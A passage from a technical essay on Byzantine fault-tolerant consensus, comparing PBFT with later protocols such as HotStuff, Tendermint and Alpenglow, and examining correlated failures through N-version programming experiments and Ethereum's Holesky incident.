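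The 2002 version also replaces the signatures in view changes, so it relies on corroboration instead of proof. Each replica reports which requests it prepared and which it voted for, without attaching the original messages. The other replicas confirm to the new primary that they received the same report, so a faulty replica can't send different reports to different peers and have them all count. The new primary looks for the request that a replica claims to have prepared in the latest view, but accepts the claim only if f + 1 replicas report voting for that request in that view or a later one. A faulty replica can falsely claim that it prepared Y in a later view than X, but no correct replica will report a matching vote.

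MACs also let a faulty client make the replicas disagree about whether a request is genuine, by attaching a valid MAC for the primary and invalid ones for the backups. A replica therefore accepts a request without a valid MAC for itself if it has received pre-prepare or prepare messages for that request from f + 1 replicas, because at least one of those replicas is correct.

### How many messages it takes

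The prepare and commit phases are expensive because every replica sends messages to every other. This table counts the messages between replicas for one request when none of them is faulty:

| Message | Formula | n = 4 (f = 1) | n = 10 (f = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-prepare | n − 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Prepare | (n − 1)² | 9 | 81 |
| Commit | n(n − 1) | 12 | 90 |
| Total | 2n(n − 1) | 24 | 180 |

The client's request and the replies add another n + 1 messages. Having 2.5 times as many replicas multiplies the number of messages between replicas by 7.5. Viewstamped Replication needs only 4 messages to survive one crash and 12 to survive three, because the backups reply only to the primary. At 100 replicas, PBFT would need 19,800 messages per request. *Why No Consensus on Consensus?* (2026), a review of blockchain protocols, still identifies this quadratic growth as PBFT's main limitation in very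 large networks.

Liskov explains that sending everything through the primary would reduce the number of messages but not the amount of data, because every replica still needs a copy of what the others signed. It would also take longer. In the version with signatures, the data sent in a view change grows even faster as replicas are added. A certificate contains 2f + 1 signatures, and a new-view message can contain 2f + 1 certificates for the same request. For each unfinished request, the primary therefore sends every backup up to 9 signatures with four replicas and up to 49 with ten.

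Batching reduces the number of messages per request. When the system is busy, the primary gives one sequence number to a group of requests, so four replicas can order 50 requests with the same 24 messages they would need to order one.

Other optimizations reduce the waiting time. An ordinary request takes five message delays from request to reply. Replicas can remove one of these delays by executing a request as soon as they have prepared it and all earlier requests have committed. To keep this safe, the client waits for 2f + 1 matching replies instead of f + 1, which shows that enough replicas have prepared the request for it to survive a view change. If a view change drops the request before the client has those replies, the replicas undo it by returning to a checkpoint. For operations that only read data, the client can ask all replicas directly and wait for 2f + 1 matching answers, which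 takes two delays.

The shortcut for reads had a flaw that went unnoticed for more than twenty years. To keep fast reads consistent with writes, clients have to wait for 2f + 1 replies to writes as well. A faulty primary can leave replica 3 behind, help replicas 1 and 2 commit, and then not reply to the client, which receives only two of the three replies it needs. Replicas 1 and 2 have executed the request, so they do not try to replace the primary. *Making Reads in BFT State Machine Replication Fast, Linearizable, and Live* (2021) showed that a malicious primary can block correct clients this way and gave two fixes. The basic protocol does not have this weakness because clients need only f + 1 replies.

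### The file-system benchmark

In 1999 many engineers thought Byzantine fault tolerance was too slow to use. To test this, Castro and Liskov built BFS, a replicated file server that followed the widely used NFS standard for sharing files over a network. They ran the server on four workstations and the client on a fifth, all with 133 MHz processors and connected by an isolated 10 Mbit/s network. The client ran the Andrew benchmark, which imitates a programmer's work by creating directories and copying, reading and compiling source files.

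BFS took 64.5 seconds on average, compared with 62.5 seconds for the standard, unreplicated NFS server on the same type of machine. The often-quoted 3% overhead comes from this comparison.

The comparison somewhat understates the protocol's overhead, because the standard server had to write some changes to disk before it replied, whereas BFS protected them by keeping copies on several machines. BFS took 26% longer than the same code without replication, which took 51.1 seconds. The client also spent much of its time computing, which hid some of the delay. For an operation that did nothing, replication raised the response time from 0.82 ms to 3.35 ms.

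No replica failed during the benchmark, and the software did not yet implement view changes or the retransmission of lost messages. The test used a single client on a quiet local network, so it did not measure performance with many users, over long distances or under attack. Castro and Liskov argued that normal operation determines performance, which is reasonable for a system that rarely has faults.

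Their 2002 tests used faster machines and a complete implementation. BFS took 14% to 22% longer than its unreplicated version on larger Andrew benchmarks, and using seven replicas instead of four added only 3%. On a benchmark that imitates an internet provider's email and web servers, where the client does less computing, replication cut throughput by 47%.

These results were good evidence that the protocol was fast enough for many services, but few adopted it. In 2024, MIT's lecture notes still described Byzantine fault tolerance as not widely used outside systems like Bitcoin, because operators prefer to prevent or detect break-ins.

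### What the protocol leaves unprotected

PBFT does not keep data secret. Every replica holds a full copy of the service's state, so an attacker who takes over one can read everything, even while the service continues to give correct answers. Clients can encrypt data that the service only stores, such as file contents, but this is hard to do for data the service has to compute on, such as an account balance that it must compare with a withdrawal.

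The protocol also doesn't stop authorized clients from making harmful requests. If someone with permission to edit a shared file fills it with garbage, every correct replica will store the same garbage. The service can limit the damage by checking permissions and by offering only operations that keep its data consistent. In a file system, for example, the operation that creates a file can always assign it an unused identifier, so a faulty client cannot give it one that belongs to another file. An administrator can also withdraw a client's permissions, and every correct replica applies the change at the same point in the order of requests.

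PBFT can't mask a bug that affects too many replicas at once, but it can mask bugs that appear only occasionally, depending on timing, even when all replicas run the same code. Castro and Liskov encountered such a bug while running their system, which kept working correctly.

PBFT needs a deterministic service, as all state machine replication does. A file server isn't deterministic by default, because it records when each file was last changed and the replicas' clocks differ. The primary can propose a time along with the request so that all replicas use the same one, but a faulty primary could propose a wrong time. The replicas therefore need a rule for checking or correcting the proposed time that gives the same result at every replica. BFS uses the proposed time if it is later than every time already used, and otherwise adds one to the latest of those. This keeps the times in order, but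 a faulty primary can still set them far into the future.

When a timestamp has to be accurate, the primary can collect clock readings from 2f + 1 replicas and include them in its proposal. Every replica then takes the median, which f false readings cannot move outside the range of the correct ones. The extra exchange slows each request, and the programmer has to find every place where the service depends on something outside the agreed requests.

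## Choosing among later protocols and trusted hardware

PBFT works well for a few replicas on a fast network. With a hundred replicas on different continents, it sends far more messages and every step of voting is slow. Later protocols send fewer messages, reduce the delay, lighten the load on the leader or need fewer replicas, but each is worse than PBFT in some other way.

### Fewer messages

Routing all of PBFT's votes through the primary would reduce the number of messages but not the amount of data, because every replica would still need everyone's signatures. *HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) solves this with threshold signatures, which combine many replicas' signatures into one of fixed size. When the leader has votes from 2f + 1 of the 3f + 1 replicas, it combines them into a quorum certificate, a short proof that any replica can check with a single public key.

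A view in HotStuff has five steps:

1. Each replica sends the new leader the latest first-round certificate it holds.
2. The leader picks the most recent of these certificates, makes a proposal that builds on it, and sends out both. The replicas vote.
3. The leader combines the votes into a first certificate and sends it out. The replicas store it and vote again.
4. The leader sends out a second certificate. Each replica now locks on the proposal, so it will reject a conflicting one unless the leader shows a certificate from a later view. It then votes a third time.
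5. The leader sends out a third certificate, and the replicas execute the request.

This takes 8(n − 1) messages. For four replicas that is 24, the same as in PBFT, but for a hundred it is 792 instead of 19,800. However, a request goes through seven message delays between proposal and execution, compared with three in PBFT.

The reduction is larger when a leader fails. The number of signatures a new PBFT primary must send grows with n³. A new HotStuff leader forwards one certificate, so the number grows only with n. Replacing a leader in HotStuff therefore takes no more signatures than keeping one, which makes it practical to change leaders often. According to *Reaching Consensus in the Byzantine Empire* (2022), HotStuff changes leaders often to protect chain quality, roughly the share of blocks that come from correct leaders.

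The third round of voting makes this simple replacement possible. Suppose replicas skipped step 3 and locked as soon as they received the first certificate. Replicas A, B and C are correct and D is faulty. A receives a certificate for X and locks, but the others move to the next view without receiving it. The new leader hears from B, C and D, learns nothing about X, and proposes Y. A refuses, so Y has only two of the three votes it needs. D votes just as the others are timing out, and the resulting certificate reaches only B, which locks on Y. In the next view, the leader hears from A, C and D and builds on X, which B refuses. D can prevent agreement indefinitely by repeating this pattern.

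With the extra round, a replica locks only after 2f + 1 replicas have confirmed that they hold the first certificate. At least f + 1 of them are correct, so a new leader that receives messages from any 2f + 1 replicas must receive one from at least one of these correct replicas.

The voting rounds all have the same form, so HotStuff can also overlap them. In the chained version, each leader's new proposal carries the certificate for the previous one. A vote for proposal 3 then also counts as a second-round vote for proposal 2 and a third-round vote for proposal 1. Each proposal still takes four views to commit, but a proposal can commit in every view.

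The strict version of HotStuff's commit rule needs proposals in four consecutive views, and a silent leader breaks that sequence. If four replicas take turns leading and one is always silent, nothing ever commits. The implementation by Yin and colleagues relaxes the rule. In their own tests with over 100 replicas, HotStuff performed about as well as BFT-SMaRt, a mature library built on PBFT, so its main advantage was replacing a leader with less communication rather than higher speed.

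### Tendermint's alternative

Tendermint keeps two rounds of voting and avoids the endless scenario by waiting. *SoK* (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026) describes it as a proof-of-stake protocol whose replicas are called validators. Validators pass votes on to their neighbours by gossip, and each counts the votes for itself, with no central collector.

In each round, one validator proposes a block and the others "prevote" for it. A validator that receives prevotes representing more than two-thirds of the stake locks on the block and "precommits" it, and a block with more than two-thirds of the precommits is final. If the round fails, the next proposer proposes the latest block for which it has received enough prevotes, without asking for reports. It cites the round in which the block received those prevotes, so that validators locked on an older block can switch.

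This works only if the proposer has already received those prevotes, so a failed round can't end until a timeout has given them time to spread. HotStuff can move on as fast as messages arrive. But Tendermint's validators sign every vote individually, so two conflicting votes in the same round prove who cheated, and the system can destroy part of the cheater's deposit. A threshold signature would hide who signed. A Tendermint validator can still go unpunished if it ignores its lock in a later round without signing two conflicting votes in the same round.

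Tendermint has secured the Cosmos Hub blockchain since 2019, and Celestia, Osmosis and the dYdX Chain run its current implementation, CometBFT, or versions of it. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi cite tests of an older version with validators in 16 cloud regions. Going from 16 to 128 validators lowered throughput by only 18%, from 535 to 438 transactions per second, so the quadratic growth in votes reduced throughput surprisingly little at this size. Crashes had a much larger effect. With 42 of the 128 validators down, throughput fell to 164 transactions per second, because every crashed proposer's turn had to time out. Even without crashes, blocks took about 2.5 seconds, including a fixed one-second pause to collect late votes.

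### Less delay

PBFT and Tendermint take three message delays to decide, one for the proposal and two for voting. The second vote ensures that a new leader can recover a decision even if only one replica has reached it. With more replicas, the first vote is enough to ensure this.

Suppose a system has six replicas, one of them faulty, and a block is final once five have voted for it. At least four of those voters are correct. A new leader collects reports from five replicas. At least three of the reports are for the final block, because only the faulty replica and the one correct replica that may not have voted for the block can report anything else. With five replicas and a threshold of four votes, the leader would collect four reports, which could split two against two. In general, with n replicas and f of them faulty, at least n − 3f reports are for the block and at most 2f are not, so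 a majority is guaranteed only if n is at least 5f + 1.

With a cleverer rule, the system needs two fewer replicas. If the old leader signed conflicting proposals, the new leader can prove that the old one was faulty and disregard its report. *Revisiting Optimal Resilience of Fast Byzantine Consensus (Extended Version)* (2021) gives a protocol for 5f − 1 replicas and proves that fewer are not enough. The protocol needs four replicas to tolerate one fault, the same as PBFT, but 49 to tolerate ten faults, compared with PBFT's 31.

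A designer can also choose a protocol that decides faster when few replicas are faulty. *Kudzu* (2025) uses 3f + 2p + 1 replicas, survives f faults, and decides after one vote when at most p replicas are actually faulty. With f = 10 and p = 2, it needs 35 replicas. If more than two fail, it takes a second vote.

*Minimmit* (Chou, Lewis-Pye and O'Grady, 2025) instead shortens the time between blocks. A block becomes final after n − f votes, but replicas start the next view after only 2f + 1. With 51 replicas and ten faults, the thresholds are 41 and 21. Any 41 voters and any 21 voters share at least 11 replicas, at least one of which is correct and voted only once. Once a block has 21 votes, therefore, no competing block in that view can become final, and the next leader can safely build on it while the remaining votes are still arriving. If a view produces no block, 21 signed requests to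 skip it also let replicas move on safely, because the rules for sending these requests prevent 21 of them from coexisting with a final block in that view.

The figures for Minimmit come from a simulation in the paper that proposed it, with 50 replicas in ten regions and delays based on measurements between Amazon data centres. Simplex, a protocol with two rounds of voting, took 299 ms to make a block final, while Minimmit and Kudzu both took 220 ms. A transaction that just missed one block waited 366 ms under Minimmit and 410 ms under Kudzu. Fifty replicas can survive 16 Byzantine faults with a protocol like Simplex but only nine with Minimmit, which is a large loss of fault tolerance for a gain of 79 ms unless users notice the difference.

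### Alpenglow on Solana

Solana, a large proof-of-stake blockchain, accepted this trade-off on 21 October 2026. Its previous protocol made a block final after 32 time slots of 400 ms, or 12.8 seconds. The replacement, which Kniep, Sliwinski and Wattenhofer introduced in *Alpenglow* (2025), runs two voting routes at the same time. A block becomes final after one round if 80% of the stake supports it, or after two rounds with 60% each, whichever happens first. The two-round route can be faster when validators with 60% of the stake are close together and reaching 80% means waiting for distant ones.

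The design assumes that malicious validators hold less than 20% of the stake. If 80% of the stake has voted for a block, only the other 20% and the malicious validators could support anything else, and together they hold less than 40%. Two blocks cannot both get 60% because the two groups of voters would overlap in at least 20% of the stake, which is more than the malicious validators hold. Solana Foundation's *Alpenglow* (2026) argues more simply that two such blocks would need 120% of the stake, but this is true only if nobody votes twice.

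Solana advertises that Alpenglow tolerates another 20% of stake being offline. Chou and colleagues, who work on a rival design, object that this extra tolerance essentially assumes a malicious leader can't carry out a form of equivocation, and that this assumption doesn't hold under partial synchrony. A cautious user would rely on the first 20% and treat the second as extra protection when network conditions are good.

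*Odontoceti* (2025) quotes Solana's justification for the lower threshold, that running a thousand malicious nodes would probably take billions of dollars in stake. This is a good argument when the threat is an attacker who buys stake, but a much weaker one when it is a shared software bug, which can occur without anyone buying stake. To make the switch, every validator had to run a client based on the same program, Agave.

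Alpenglow's promised time to finality is about 150 ms. Kniep and colleagues got this number from simulations that left out computing time, and the Solana Foundation calls it an expectation that depends on where the stake is located. About 65% of the stake was within 50 ms of Zurich at the time of the simulations. Chorus One's *Distilling Information from Alpenglow Consensus* warns that shorter time limits and lower trading revenues may push validators even closer together.

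When Kniep, Sliwinski and Wattenhofer proposed the change in *SIMD-0326*, one participant in the debate would not support it without a plan for testing and fallback. Developers and validators later rehearsed the switch for months, but Thompson's *Solana's Alpenglow Upgrade Faces Tests of Speed and Trust* (2026) reports failures on the test network and complaints about how they were disclosed. The switch itself took about 900 ms.

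Alpenglow also combines votes into a compact certificate that still identifies the voters. Kniep, Sliwinski and Wattenhofer explain in *Quantumglow* (2026) that a certificate is one 192-byte signature plus one bit per validator to show who signed. For Solana's 654 validators at the switch, that is about 274 bytes. A powerful quantum computer could forge these signatures, and the quantum-resistant methods of combining signatures are far slower or produce far larger results. Quantumglow avoids combining signatures but needs an extra round of messages when the network is in trouble.

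### More throughput

Block data is a bigger load than votes, but it can be overlooked when the focus is on counting votes. A leader that sends a 10 MB block to 99 other replicas uploads 990 MB, while the other replicas' connections are mostly unused.

Erasure coding spreads this load. The leader turns the block into n fragments, any n − 2f of which are enough to rebuild it, and sends each replica a different one. The replicas then send their fragments to one another. With 100 replicas and 33 faults, each fragment is 1/34 of the block, so the leader and every other replica each upload about 29 MB, about three times the block's size. *The Carnot Bound* (2026) gives this factor of three for the straightforward method and looks for ways to reduce it.

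Graph-based protocols let every replica propose at the same time, and they separate spreading the data from agreeing on its order. In each round of Narwhal, a replica packs transactions into a block, adds links to at least 2f + 1 blocks from the previous round, and sends it to the other replicas. They store the block and return a signature, but sign only one block per author in each round. Once a block has 2f + 1 signatures, its author has a certificate showing that correct replicas hold the data and that no conflicting block from the same author and round can be certified. The blocks and links form a directed acyclic graph, in which links lead only to earlier blocks. The graph can keep growing even while the replicas cannot agree on an order.

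Bullshark derives the order from this graph without sending further votes. In every second round, one replica's block serves as the anchor, and each block in the next round that links to it counts as a vote. An anchor commits once it has f + 1 votes. This is enough because every block after the voting round links, directly or through other blocks, to 2f + 1 blocks from that round, and so has a path to at least one of the votes. A replica that missed the votes finds the anchor by following links back from a later anchor. Each correct replica then orders all the blocks reachable from the anchor by the same fixed rule, so they all get the same list.

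Certificates make Bullshark slow, since each round of the graph takes three message delays and an anchor needs two rounds. Mysticeti omits certificates, so replicas sign and send their blocks, then use the links between blocks to determine which have enough support. This cuts the minimum to three message delays. However, a faulty replica can then put two conflicting blocks in the graph, so the commit rule has to handle equivocation that Narwhal would have stopped earlier. The Sui blockchain replaced Bullshark with Mysticeti in 2024. Odontoceti applies the 5f + 1 assumption to a graph and commits in two rounds.

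### Fewer replicas

A small trusted device in each replica can stop a faulty replica from signing conflicting messages, which signatures alone can't do. The device holds a signing key and a counter that only goes up, and it signs each message together with a new counter value.

Suppose a faulty primary wants to send X to one replica and Y to another. Its trusted device signs X as number 7, so it must sign Y as number 8. Replicas process each sender's messages in order without skipping any, so the one that receives Y waits for number 7, which can only be X. To tolerate f faults, the system needs 2f + 1 replicas and quorums of f + 1. Any two quorums share at least one replica, and even if that replica is faulty, it cannot send them conflicting votes without being detected. Three replicas can therefore survive one Byzantine fault, and 21 can survive ten.

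A2M, an early design, used a trusted append-only log. TrInc showed that a counter and a key were enough. MinBFT is a replication protocol built on such a counter, and it needs one round of voting after the proposal instead of two. All three designs assume that the trusted device never misbehaves, even inside a replica that an attacker controls.

Gupta and colleagues, in *Dissecting BFT Consensus*, made three criticisms of protocols with 2f + 1 replicas:

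- A client may be left without an answer. A quorum can consist of f faulty replicas and one correct one, and if the faulty ones don't reply, the client gets one answer when it needs f + 1.
- An attacker who can reset the device to an earlier state can make it issue number 7 twice, and two conflicting requests can then both commit.
- A single counter makes a replica handle requests one after another, which limits throughput.

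Gupta and colleagues recommended keeping 3f + 1 replicas and using trusted devices to make the protocol faster. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023) replies that the first problem isn't specific to trusted devices and has known fixes that need neither extra replicas nor a slower protocol. The reply is convincing, because PBFT's shortcut for reads could leave clients stuck in a similar way, and here the one correct replica can forward the signed votes to those that fell behind. The paper also finds parts of Gupta and colleagues' proposed protocols imprecise or underspecified. The throughput problem is an engineering one, since a device can hold several counters.

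The reset problem is more serious, and research in 2025 made it look worse. Three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, broke the protected areas that Intel and AMD processors provide for sensitive programs. In each, the researchers put a cheap device between the processor and its memory. WireTap and TEE.fail recorded the encrypted traffic. Because the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted value, the researchers could recover secret keys, including those that prove a protected area genuine. Battering RAM redirected memory accesses so that an attacker could feed the processor old data. An attacker with a stolen key could imitate the counter in ordinary software and sign two messages with the same counter value. In a system of three replicas, one such attacker can make the other two execute different requests.

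Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to resist attackers with physical access. That limit is reasonable for a company that keeps its replicas in its own locked rooms, but not for an open blockchain, where the protocol has to guard against the owner of each machine. A smart card or similar chip can hold the counter instead of a full processor, keeping it in internal memory where there is no external connection to tap, but such chips are slow and users still have to trust their manufacturer.

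### Matching a protocol to a system

All the protocols in this table can run under partial synchrony, and Bullshark also has an asynchronous version. Steps are message delays from proposal to decision when the leader is correct.

| Protocol | Replicas | Steps | Growth in messages | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT | 3f + 1 | 3 | n² | BFT-SMaRt library |
| HotStuff | 3f + 1 | 7 | n | Flow blockchain, in modified form |
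| Tendermint | 3f + 1 | 3, each spread by gossip | n² | Cosmos Hub, Celestia, dYdX Chain |
| Alpenglow | 5f + 1 | 2 or 3 | n² | Solana |
| Minimmit | 5f + 1 | 2 | n² | Its authors' simulations |
| Narwhal with Bullshark | 3f + 1 | 6 | n² per round of up to n blocks | Sui until 2024 |
| Mysticeti | 3f + 1 | 3 | n² per round of up to n blocks | Sui |
| MinBFT | 2f + 1 | 2 | n² | Mainly research prototypes |

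Anything more elaborate than PBFT is hard to justify for four replicas in one data centre. HotStuff would send as many messages as PBFT and take more than twice as many steps, and a graph-based protocol would solve a bandwidth problem that four replicas rarely have. MinBFT would need three machines instead of four, which is worth considering if the machines are expensive and no untrusted person has physical access to them.

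The choice is harder when a hundred replicas have different owners. If data volume is the bottleneck, a graph-based protocol or erasure coding will help more than more efficient voting. If the owners need to punish cheating, they should keep signatures that identify each voter. A protocol with 5f + 1 replicas makes sense only if its designer can explain why a fifth of them will never be faulty at the same time, and the price of stake is only part of that explanation.

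## Keeping components from failing together

The proofs of Byzantine fault-tolerant protocols allow the f faulty components to collude, and He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, note that the Byzantine model does not assume components fail independently. Designers still need independence to justify their belief that no more than f components will be faulty at once. If a single bug affects f + 1 replicas, the protocol guarantees nothing, even if those replicas never collude.

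Castro and Liskov write that for replicas to fail independently when there are attackers, each should run its own implementation of the service on a different operating system, with its own root password and administrator.

### How a shared bug changes the arithmetic

Suppose each of four replicas independently has a 1% chance of failing in some period. The chance that none fails is 0.99⁴, or 0.9606, and the chance that exactly one fails is 0.0388. That leaves a chance of about 0.0006 for two or more failures, which four replicas cannot survive. Now suppose all four run the same program, and there is also a 0.001 chance of a bug that makes them all fail.

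| Replicas | Faults survived (f) | Chance of too many faults, no shared bug | Chance with the shared bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.00003 | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.000002 | 0.0010 |

Going from four replicas to seven would make failure about 17 times less likely without the bug, but the bug limits the reduction in risk to a third. No number of replicas can bring the risk below 0.001. Halving the chance of the bug would reduce the risk almost as much as adding three replicas.

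Attackers make shared flaws more dangerous. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, point out that finding an unknown flaw takes time, but reusing it on an identical replica takes very little. If the replicas have no flaws in common, the attacker needs f + 1 different flaws, and someone may patch the first before the attacker finds the last. Yu (2023), in *Fault Independence in Blockchain*, observes that extra identical replicas do help against dishonest operators, because such an operator doesn't control other people's machines.

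Hardware has common causes of failure too. *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance* (Butler, 2008), a NASA guide, lists several, including processor design errors, manufacturing defects, lightning and a shared power supply. Designers of critical systems therefore divide them into fault containment regions, which are physically separate, electrically isolated and separately powered. Two computers in the same region should count as one when the designer works out how many faults the system can survive.

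### An experiment with 27 programs

N-version programming is meant to make software failures independent. Several teams write programs from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared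 the results with those of a 28th program that had already been tested extensively.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Common teaching did not cause the shared faults, since all those in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

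Some mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. The specification was clear on both points. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar.

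Voting still made failure about 18 times less likely. On average, a single program failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, and a group of three failed on 4 in 100,000. If the same programs had failed independently, voting would have made failure more than 600 times less likely.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students attacked the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson give a detailed response in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

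The critics mainly complained that the programmers had worked too casually, and that a stricter process with more testing would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson reply that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, though they concede that one of these comparisons may be unfair. They also cite a study of eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. This is plausible, because testers can overlook the same cases as programmers.

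The critics also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. That count doesn't measure joint failures, since Knight and Leveson found that quite different faults, in unrelated parts of two programs, could make both fail on the same input. They add that UCLA's 64-page specification dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

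A third objection was that a majority of programs can fail in different ways, in which case the voter finds no agreement and produces no wrong output. Knight and Leveson answer that a system that gives no output has also failed. The objection has merit when stopping is safe, as in Gothenburg, where railway signals turned red if two programs disagreed. But it doesn't explain away the results, because the programs' outputs were all yes-or-no values, so two wrong answers to the same question had to be identical. Counting the votes separately for each value didn't change the results.

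The best evidence for Knight and Leveson's conclusion is a NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. The study used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. Voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002, so diversity again helped, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently.

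Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at the failure rates life-critical systems require, no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently. A designer may reasonably use several programs, but should not multiply their failure rates together and present the result as the system's failure rate.

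Cost has also discouraged N-version programming, since N programs cost about N times as much to write as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that cheap AI-written code has revived experiments with the method, although language models can share errors too.

### Using software that already exists

Combining existing products is cheaper than commissioning new ones. Garcia and colleagues examined 18 years of reports in the US National Vulnerability Database, covering 11 operating systems from the BSD, Solaris, Linux and Windows families. Most pairs of systems shared relatively few flaws. They counted every shared flaw as though one attack could exploit it on both systems, which probably overstates the danger. But the database cannot include flaws that nobody has reported, and those are the most dangerous to a fully patched system.

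The paper also describes earlier work on four database servers, in which only a few bugs affected more than one server and none made more than two fail together. These results are a good reason to mix products, though an administrator then has to maintain and patch several systems.

A compiler can also produce different versions of a program from the same source code. *Towards a Practical Survivable Intrusion Tolerant Replication System*, by Platania, Obenshain and colleagues, describes a working system that uses this method. If each version arranges its memory differently, an attack that takes over one replica will probably only crash another. But all the versions still share any mistakes in the program's logic or configuration.

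### Three programs with the same blind spot

Validators on Ethereum, a proof-of-stake blockchain, can choose among several separately developed programs for executing transactions, so a bug in one should affect only the validators that run it. On 24 February 2025, this protection failed on Holesky, a public Ethereum test network.

Ethereum's Pectra upgrade required the programs to look for deposits at a particular address. Beiko and Havel (2025), in *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem*, report that three programs, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the wrong address. Some used the main network's address, while others had none set and defaulted to zero. Two others, Erigon and Reth, worked correctly, according to EthStaker's *Holesky invalid block* (2025).

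Although their wrong settings were not all the same, all three programs looked for deposits in the wrong place, so they accepted a block with an incorrect record of them. Most of the network ran one of these programs. Seri-Levi explains in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* that a supermajority therefore voted for the invalid block, which became part of a "justified" checkpoint, the stage before blocks become final. The voting software then ignored any chain that did not build on that checkpoint, so even validators with correct programs struggled to follow the valid chain.

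Developers found the cause within an hour and soon released fixes, but the network went two weeks without making any block final. Validators that had voted for the invalid chain couldn't simply switch to the valid one, because their software blocked them from signing conflicting votes, which the network penalizes. On 28 February, operators tried to disable this protection together, but too few took part to reach the necessary two-thirds. The valid chain became final again on 10 March. By then, so many validators were waiting to leave that the queue would take about a year to clear, according to *Holesky and Hoodi Testnet Updates* (Beiko, 2025), or about a year and a half, according to the post-mortem. The developers launched a new test network, Hoodi, to replace Holesky.

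In the Ethereum Foundation's *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports*, Besu's developers conclude that a program should stop with an error when a setting is missing rather than use a default. They also suggest that all the programs share one configuration. That would prevent mismatches, but a mistake in the shared configuration would affect every program, including those that were configured correctly on Holesky. Keeping the configurations separate and comparing them before an upgrade is safer, and a new command called eth_config makes the comparison easier.

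A later bug had a much smaller effect because it affected only one program, Prysm. After the Fusaka upgrade, the bug reduced voting participation by roughly Prysm's share of the network, according to the Ethereum Foundation. Participation returned to its usual 96% within about six hours.

### Counting when the risks are unequal

A simple threshold treats every group of f replicas alike, even if some groups are much more likely to fail together than others. The University of Texas course notes *Do we have a quorum?* describe a more flexible method developed by Malkhi and Reiter. The designer lists the fail-prone sets, which are groups of components that could all be faulty at the same time. The system must survive as long as all the faulty components belong to one set on the list.

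As with a threshold, the components outside any one fail-prone set form a quorum, and any two quorums must share at least one correct component. Two quorums that leave out fail-prone sets P and Q share everything outside P and Q. This overlap could be entirely faulty only if a third fail-prone set, R, covered all of it, and then P, Q and R together would cover the whole system. No three fail-prone sets may therefore cover the system. Hirt and Maurer found the same condition for joint computation on secret data. If every group of f components is a fail-prone set, the condition becomes the familiar n > 3f.

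Suppose ten replicas come from four suppliers, with four from supplier A and two each from B, C and D. A standard Byzantine protocol with ten replicas tolerates three faults and needs quorums of seven. If a bug stops all four of A's replicas, only six remain and the service halts. If an attacker controls those four, they can vote for one request with three of the other replicas and for a conflicting request with the remaining three, giving both requests seven votes.

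The replicas from each supplier can instead form a fail-prone set. Any three of these sets contain at most eight of the ten replicas, so the list passes the test. A quorum consists of all the replicas from any three suppliers. If A fails, the six replicas from B, C and D can continue. Any two quorums share two whole suppliers, at least one of which is correct. A client can trust a result once replicas from two different suppliers have returned it.

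This design handles ordinary breakdowns badly. If one replica from B and one from C crash, every quorum is missing a member. The designer can correct this with a longer list that contains every pair of replicas and every group of A's four replicas plus one other. Any three of these sets cover at most nine replicas. A quorum is now any eight replicas, or any five of the six from B, C and D.

| Faulty replicas | Threshold of three | One set per supplier | Longer list |
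|---|---|---|---|
| All four from A | Fails | Survives | Survives |
| All four from A and one from B | Fails | Fails | Survives |
| One each from B and C | Survives | Fails | Survives |
| One each from B, C and D | Survives | Fails | Fails |

The longer list is the best choice if a fault in A's product is more likely than three separate breakdowns at the other suppliers. The test is stricter for some simple storage systems, in which replicas don't consult one another and data carries no signatures. No four fail-prone sets may together cover such a system, so four suppliers would not be enough.

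Suppliers are only one source of shared failures. A designer should also record each replica's operating system, configuration, power supply, location and administrator, and consider every group of replicas that shares one of these. A list based only on who wrote the software would have missed the danger on Holesky. If all the replicas depend on one thing that could plausibly fail, such as a single configuration file, they can all fail together and no choice of quorums will help.

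On an open network, nobody can compile such a list reliably, because anyone may join with any software. Yu suggests having participants use trusted hardware to prove what they are running, and measuring the network's diversity by its entropy, which grows as voting power spreads more evenly over more configurations. Eight replicas with equal voting power and different configurations have an entropy of 3 bits. Even assuming every mining pool had a different configuration, Bitcoin's entropy in February 2023 was below 3 bits, because a few large pools held most of the computing power.

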